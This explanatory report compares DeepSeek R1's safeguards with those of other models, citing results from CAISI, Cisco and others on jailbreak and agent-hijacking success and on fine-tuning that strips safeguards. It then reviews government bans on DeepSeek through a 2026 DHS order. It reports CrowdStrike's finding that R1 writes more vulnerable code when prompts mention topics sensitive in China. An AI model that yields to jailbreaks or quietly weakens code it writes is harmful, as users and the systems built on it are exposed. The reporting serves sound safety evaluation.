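DeepSeek published its own safety results in a later version of its R1 paper. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said that the filters on its own service raised safety well above that level. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content. Judging by Enkrypt AI's figures, the comparison with GPT-4o is slightly too favorable to R1, but it is closer to the results of the early outside tests than the "11 times" headline was.

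### Whether open weights explain the gap

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who develops deliberately uncensored models, complained that CAISI had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. Hartford argued that open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones, and that DeepSeek's poor results therefore reflected its openness and small safety budget.

Hartford's argument has some merit. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without a company filter. It must have reached GPT-5 and Opus 4 through an online service, where a filter could have stopped some requests, because their developers have never released the weights. Ticong's statement that CAISI ran all the models from downloaded weights therefore can't be right. The 565 requests that OpenAI's filter rejected in Arrieta and colleagues' test give an idea of how much difference a filter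 can make. Llama's 96% in Cisco's test also fits Hartford's argument.

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes safety as "foundational" to OpenAI's approach to open models. NIST's summary gives no separate jailbreaking score for gpt-oss. If the 8% is an equal average over all four American models, gpt-oss could have answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, and only if the other three answered none. Even 32% would be about a third of R1-0528's rate. This limit does not apply if CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average. Hartford called the larger gpt-oss model "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gave no figures, and a model that resists a common technique can still fail against a cleverer one.

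Models whose weights are kept secret can have weak safeguards too. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco tested 15 closed models and found that attack success rates ranged from about 2% to 65% with a single message and from about 8% to 88% over a longer conversation. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the rate over longer conversations was 45 percentage points lower when one setting was changed. With such a wide range among closed models, a developer's safety work must matter a lot, whether or not it releases the weights.

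Open weights make safeguards easier to remove, since anyone with the files can retrain the model. But *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, could remove the safeguards from leading closed models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as from R1. The refusal rates above do not measure this kind of tampering. The missing filters probably explain some of the gap between R1 and American models, and DeepSeek's weaker safety training probably explains much of the rest.

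### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

By 2026, leading models had become much better at refusing harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Three of the four models that the cloud company Ubicloud compared refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench's requests. DeepSeek's models had improved at this too. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every harmful request put to it directly, but that their attacks still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. They used DeepSeek's official API, so any filters the company applied there did not stop the attacks.

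CAISI's main report on V4, in May 2026, covered the model's abilities and cost but gave no results for its safeguards. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined the safeguards of another Chinese open-weight model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, though attacks that CAISI's software had tailored to the model were more successful. CAISI had again run the open models without extra filters and the American models with their filters on, so GLM-5.2 resisted these requests and attacks through its training alone.

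GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. It never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, though the requests did not sound malicious. CAISI also warned that people who host the model themselves can still remove its refusals. But GLM-5.2 resisted the kind of public jailbreak that had worked on R1-0528 nearly every time. Since GLM-5.2 is also an open model from a Chinese company, R1's weakness was not inevitable for an open model or a Chinese one.

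## What governments cited when they restricted DeepSeek

Most governments that restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 objected to a Chinese company holding their data. They rarely mentioned a specific security lapse, and none of the measures in the table below was based on a test of R1's safeguards. Lawmakers and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later made more use of outside findings.

### The first restrictions

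The table gives the reasons that each authority announced or that journalists reported at the time.

| Date in 2025 | Authority | What it restricted | Main reason | Outside finding named in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Pentagon's network agency | DeepSeek's website on Pentagon networks | Staff were connecting to servers in China | No |
| About 30 January | US House administrators | Official House use | Attackers were using DeepSeek to spread malware | No |
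| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority | Processing of Italian users' data | DeepSeek's answers about privacy were inadequate | No |
| 31 January | Taiwan's digital ministry | Use by government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data crossing the border, and possible leaks, from a Chinese product | No |
| 31 January | Governor of Texas | State devices | Data harvesting by China | No |
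| 4 February | Australia's Home Affairs department | Federal systems and devices | Heavy data collection and exposure to a foreign government's orders | No |
| By 6 February | South Korean ministries | Ministry computers | Possible leaks of official data | No |
| 10 February | Governor of New York | State devices and networks | Foreign surveillance, censorship and data harvesting | No |
| 11 February | Governor of Virginia | State devices and networks | Risk to state data from the Chinese Communist Party | No |
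| 15 February | South Korea's privacy regulator | New downloads of the app | Gaps in the privacy policy and data sent to other companies | The regulator's own analysis |

Italy's order and South Korea's pause in downloads protected the public. The other restrictions were government-device bans, which keep a product off official devices or networks but don't restrict private use. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state order that covered contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network, which would include visitors. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep other Chinese AI models off state devices too.

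### Measures that came before the findings

The US Navy warned its members about DeepSeek on 24 January, and the Pentagon began blocking it on 28 January. Wiz disclosed DeepSeek's open database on 29 January, so the disclosure cannot have prompted either step.

According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the Navy later explained that its warning applied existing limits on using public AI tools for official work. Those limits also covered ChatGPT, so the warning may not have been a decision about DeepSeek specifically.

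Italy's regulator issued its order a day after Wiz's disclosure, but it had sent DeepSeek its questions before the disclosure, on 28 January. It acted when the two DeepSeek companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. That reply would probably have led to an order even without Wiz's disclosure.

The US House, Taiwan, Texas and NASA acted within about two days of the disclosure, so their officials could have read about it. But Taiwan was applying rules from 2019 that keep products it considers a danger to national information security out of government, which better explains its decision. Chinese ownership better explains the Texas ban. The governor's announcement also banned the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8, which had Chinese owners but no connection to DeepSeek's database.

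Cisco published its jailbreak results on 31 January, too late to have influenced most of these measures. Australia issued its ban on 4 February, two days before NowSecure reported on DeepSeek's iPhone app. Only New York, Virginia and South Korea's privacy regulator acted after all the best-known findings were public.

### Reasons in the orders and announcements

New York and Virginia could have cited findings from Wiz, Cisco, NowSecure and Feroot by the time they acted, but their governors spoke in general terms about surveillance and the Chinese Communist Party. Officials may have read a finding without naming it. But no government in the table mentioned the open database full of chats, even though it would have been easy to cite when justifying a ban.

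Australia gave the clearest legal reason. Its Home Affairs department objected to how much data DeepSeek collected and to a foreign government's power to demand that data in ways that conflict with Australian law. South Australia gave the same reason for its ruling. Neither argument depended on a flaw in DeepSeek's security.

House administrators told staff that attackers were already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software. This security concern was separate from the open database and had little to do with where DeepSeek keeps its data.

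South Korea is the best example of technical evidence leading to a restriction. Its regulator examined the service itself, found that DeepSeek was passing data to other companies, and recommended that DeepSeek suspend downloads until it complied with Korean privacy law. DeepSeek agreed, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

Tests of R1's safeguards had more influence on debates in legislatures. A written submission to the Kansas legislature warned that R1 was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and that people could manipulate it into giving instructions for bioweapons or promoting self-harm. The submission also objected to DeepSeek storing data in China.

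Critics of the bans replied that American AI services raise the same concerns about data. One commentator in Security Magazine's *Lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on government devices* argued that AI services of any origin are under constant attack, and called for controls on what people share with all of them. Some authorities already took this view. South Korea's government had urged its ministries to be careful with both DeepSeek and ChatGPT. According to TechSpot, the US House banned Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 because congressional data might reach unapproved cloud services, then allowed it in September 2025 with extra legal and data protections.

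The Copilot case also suggests why the US government can reasonably treat Microsoft and DeepSeek differently. Microsoft could offer the House terms that dealt with its concern, but no contract with an American customer could free DeepSeek from Chinese intelligence law. The critics' objection is stronger in Italy, South Korea or Australia, where American services are also foreign and American courts and agencies can demand data from them. Officials there have to argue that they trust the US government more than China's, which may well be true but is a political judgment about allies.

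### What device bans could prevent

A device ban keeps official documents out of DeepSeek's hosted service. It would make sense as a response to either the general worry about Chinese law or the specific lapse Wiz found, so its scope doesn't show which mattered more.

A ban on government devices is a poor response to the jailbreak results, because someone who wants R1's help with ransomware can still use a personal phone or download the weights. If Cisco's 100% attack success rate had been the main concern, governments would have tried to limit the public's access to R1. That would have been difficult, because people around the world had already downloaded the weights.

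The early bans mostly concerned DeepSeek's app and website. The objection that Australia and others raised about data does not apply to a downloaded copy of R1, which sends nothing to China. Weak safeguards still matter to a government that builds R1 into its own software, because attackers could hijack an agent based on it even on the government's own servers. That would be a sound reason to exclude DeepSeek's models from government purchasing.

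### Bills in Congress

On 6 February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, announced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Gottheimer said the United States had evidence that DeepSeek's technology was designed to steal Americans' data, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Bill Seeks to Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*. LaHood said the bill would close "backdoor operations".

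The sponsors probably had in mind Feroot's discovery of login code linked to China Mobile, which the Associated Press had reported the day before. If so, they overstated it, because the testers had not seen any data reach China Mobile. But they were at least reacting to a technical finding, unlike most of the authorities in the table.

A Senate bill, S.765, applied to the DeepSeek app and any successor app or service offered by High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, or by a company that High Flyer owns. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* says the White House budget office would have had 60 days after enactment to write standards for removing the software. The bill's definition suits a phone app, but it is much less clear that it would cover a copy of R1 that an American company had downloaded and built into its own product.

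On 29 January, the day of Wiz's disclosure, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that went much further, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, which could have included private citizens downloading R1's weights. Its penalties came from export control law, under which deliberate violations can carry up to 20 years in prison.

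Hawley's bill is the only one of these proposals that could have limited the public's access to R1. He argued that American money and data flowing into Chinese AI would end up being used against the United States. His argument did not rest on jailbreak tests, and Cisco had not yet published its results at the time.

Senators later cited R1's weak safeguards in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 1 August 2025, released by the Office of Senator Young (2025). They wrote that R1 produced potentially harmful content more often than comparable American models, and they thought it had probably not gone through comprehensive red-teaming before release. They also mentioned a Wall Street Journal reporter who had got R1 to write a social media campaign encouraging self-harm among teenagers. The letter was about open weights and the applications companies might build on them, where those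 findings are most relevant.

### The House committee's report

The House Select Committee on the CCP published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. Its main accusations were that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers to suit the Communist Party, probably copied American models, and appears to have used Nvidia chips that the US bars companies from selling to China.

None of these reasons concerns the open database Wiz found or Cisco's jailbreaks. The committee also alleged that the app created security vulnerabilities for its users, which is closer to NowSecure's complaint, but it gave more prominence to the China Mobile connection that Feroot had reported.

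Two of the committee's four accusations, that DeepSeek copied American models and that it obtained restricted chips, do not concern users' safety. The committee's case was about competition with China, and the security findings were one part of it.

### The Homeland Security order

By 2026, the restrictions had spread from individual agencies to the whole US government. In December 2025, Congress passed a law aimed at DeepSeek's use in national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DHS then ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order became public on 19 October 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the next day.

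Accounts differ on the date of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian IT systems. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dated the letter from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin to 26 June. But Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) both report that the published order carries an "Original Release Date" of 24 July. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also places the order in July. 24 July is the better date to use, though DHS has not explained the discrepancy.

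The date matters to agencies because they had 60 days from the order's issue to ask for an exception. Counted from 24 July, this period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public learned of the order. Johnson described the rule as a requirement to apply 60 days in advance, which seems to be a misreading.

DHS acted under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, which created a council to review suspicious suppliers and recommend action. DHS can then exclude a supplier from civilian agencies, while the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own parts of government. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council takes referrals from outside government and considers both public and non-public information. DHS may therefore have had unpublished reasons for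 the order.

The first reason it published concerned data. Mullin pointed to DeepSeek's servers in China and the authorities' broad access to private companies there. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, quotes the warning that data from officials or vendors "could produce actionable intelligence on US persons and/or government programs". Australia had made much the same argument in February 2025. EconoTimes notes that Mullin did not report a confirmed breach.

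He also cited security flaws. According to Bot Mutiny, the footnotes to the ban order cite one of the early findings, NowSecure's analysis of the iPhone app, along with a House select committee report and DeepSeek's privacy policy. If DHS relied on the committee's report for its account of where data goes, Feroot's finding also contributed indirectly.

NowSecure's tests were nearly a year and a half old by the time of the order, and DeepSeek had reportedly fixed some flaws since then. The tests are fair evidence that DeepSeek had been careless, but they only weakly support the claim that its app still had critical vulnerabilities in July 2026. DHS would have needed a new test to establish that.

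Even less evidence supports Mullin's warning that the models "may contain malware." The only research cited for it concerns the iPhone app, according to *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article on The Stochastic Parrot, a site that AI systems run. Flaws in how an app sends data don't show whether a file of model weights contains malicious code. Protect AI had found dangerous code only in altered copies of R1, not in the official files.

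This weakness matters because the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency may have to remove an American company's software if a DeepSeek model runs inside it. The Stochastic Parrot reports that DHS never used the word "weights" and did not define "implementations", but a model DeepSeek developed would seem to count as a DeepSeek product wherever it runs. DHS also knew the difference between hosting arrangements, since it limited its complaint about personal data at sign-up to "DeepSeek-hosted instances".

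DHS's arguments about Chinese storage mostly don't apply to a copy on an American server, though its arguments about malware and other vulnerabilities still do. The government had better evidence. Ten months earlier, NIST had published CAISI's finding that attackers could hijack agents built on a DeepSeek model far more easily than agents built on American models. That danger remains when the model runs locally, but DHS did not cite the finding, according to The Stochastic Parrot.

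The House China Select Committee answered the point about local copies more directly in a later letter to the Commerce Department, which cited tests of DeepSeek's open weights that the security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025. CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. Such a flaw would be present on any server running the model. It is a reason to be careful with code R1 writes, but it does not mean that the model sends data to anyone.

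### China's charge of politicisation

When governments restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, China's Foreign Ministry accused them of politicising technology and trade. Its spokesperson Mao Ning repeated the charge on 20 October 2026, adding that the US was "overstretching the concept of national security". DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

Officials have mainly cited Chinese law. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, also said his government's approach did not depend on a product's country of origin. That is hard to reconcile with a ban based on what a foreign government can demand of a company, since that government is the one in the company's home country. But a rule based on such legal demands can affect Chinese companies more than others without being a pretext for targeting them.

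The American order is more open to criticism for naming only DeepSeek. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, are subject to the same Chinese laws, and Johnson notes that their models have also worried US officials. If DHS's reasoning about data is right, it also applies to their hosted services. The Georgia and Kansas bills were more consistent on this point.

In June 2026, Reuters reported that the US government had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to them, even though an interagency committee had approved the additions the year before. According to OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek*, the Trump administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.
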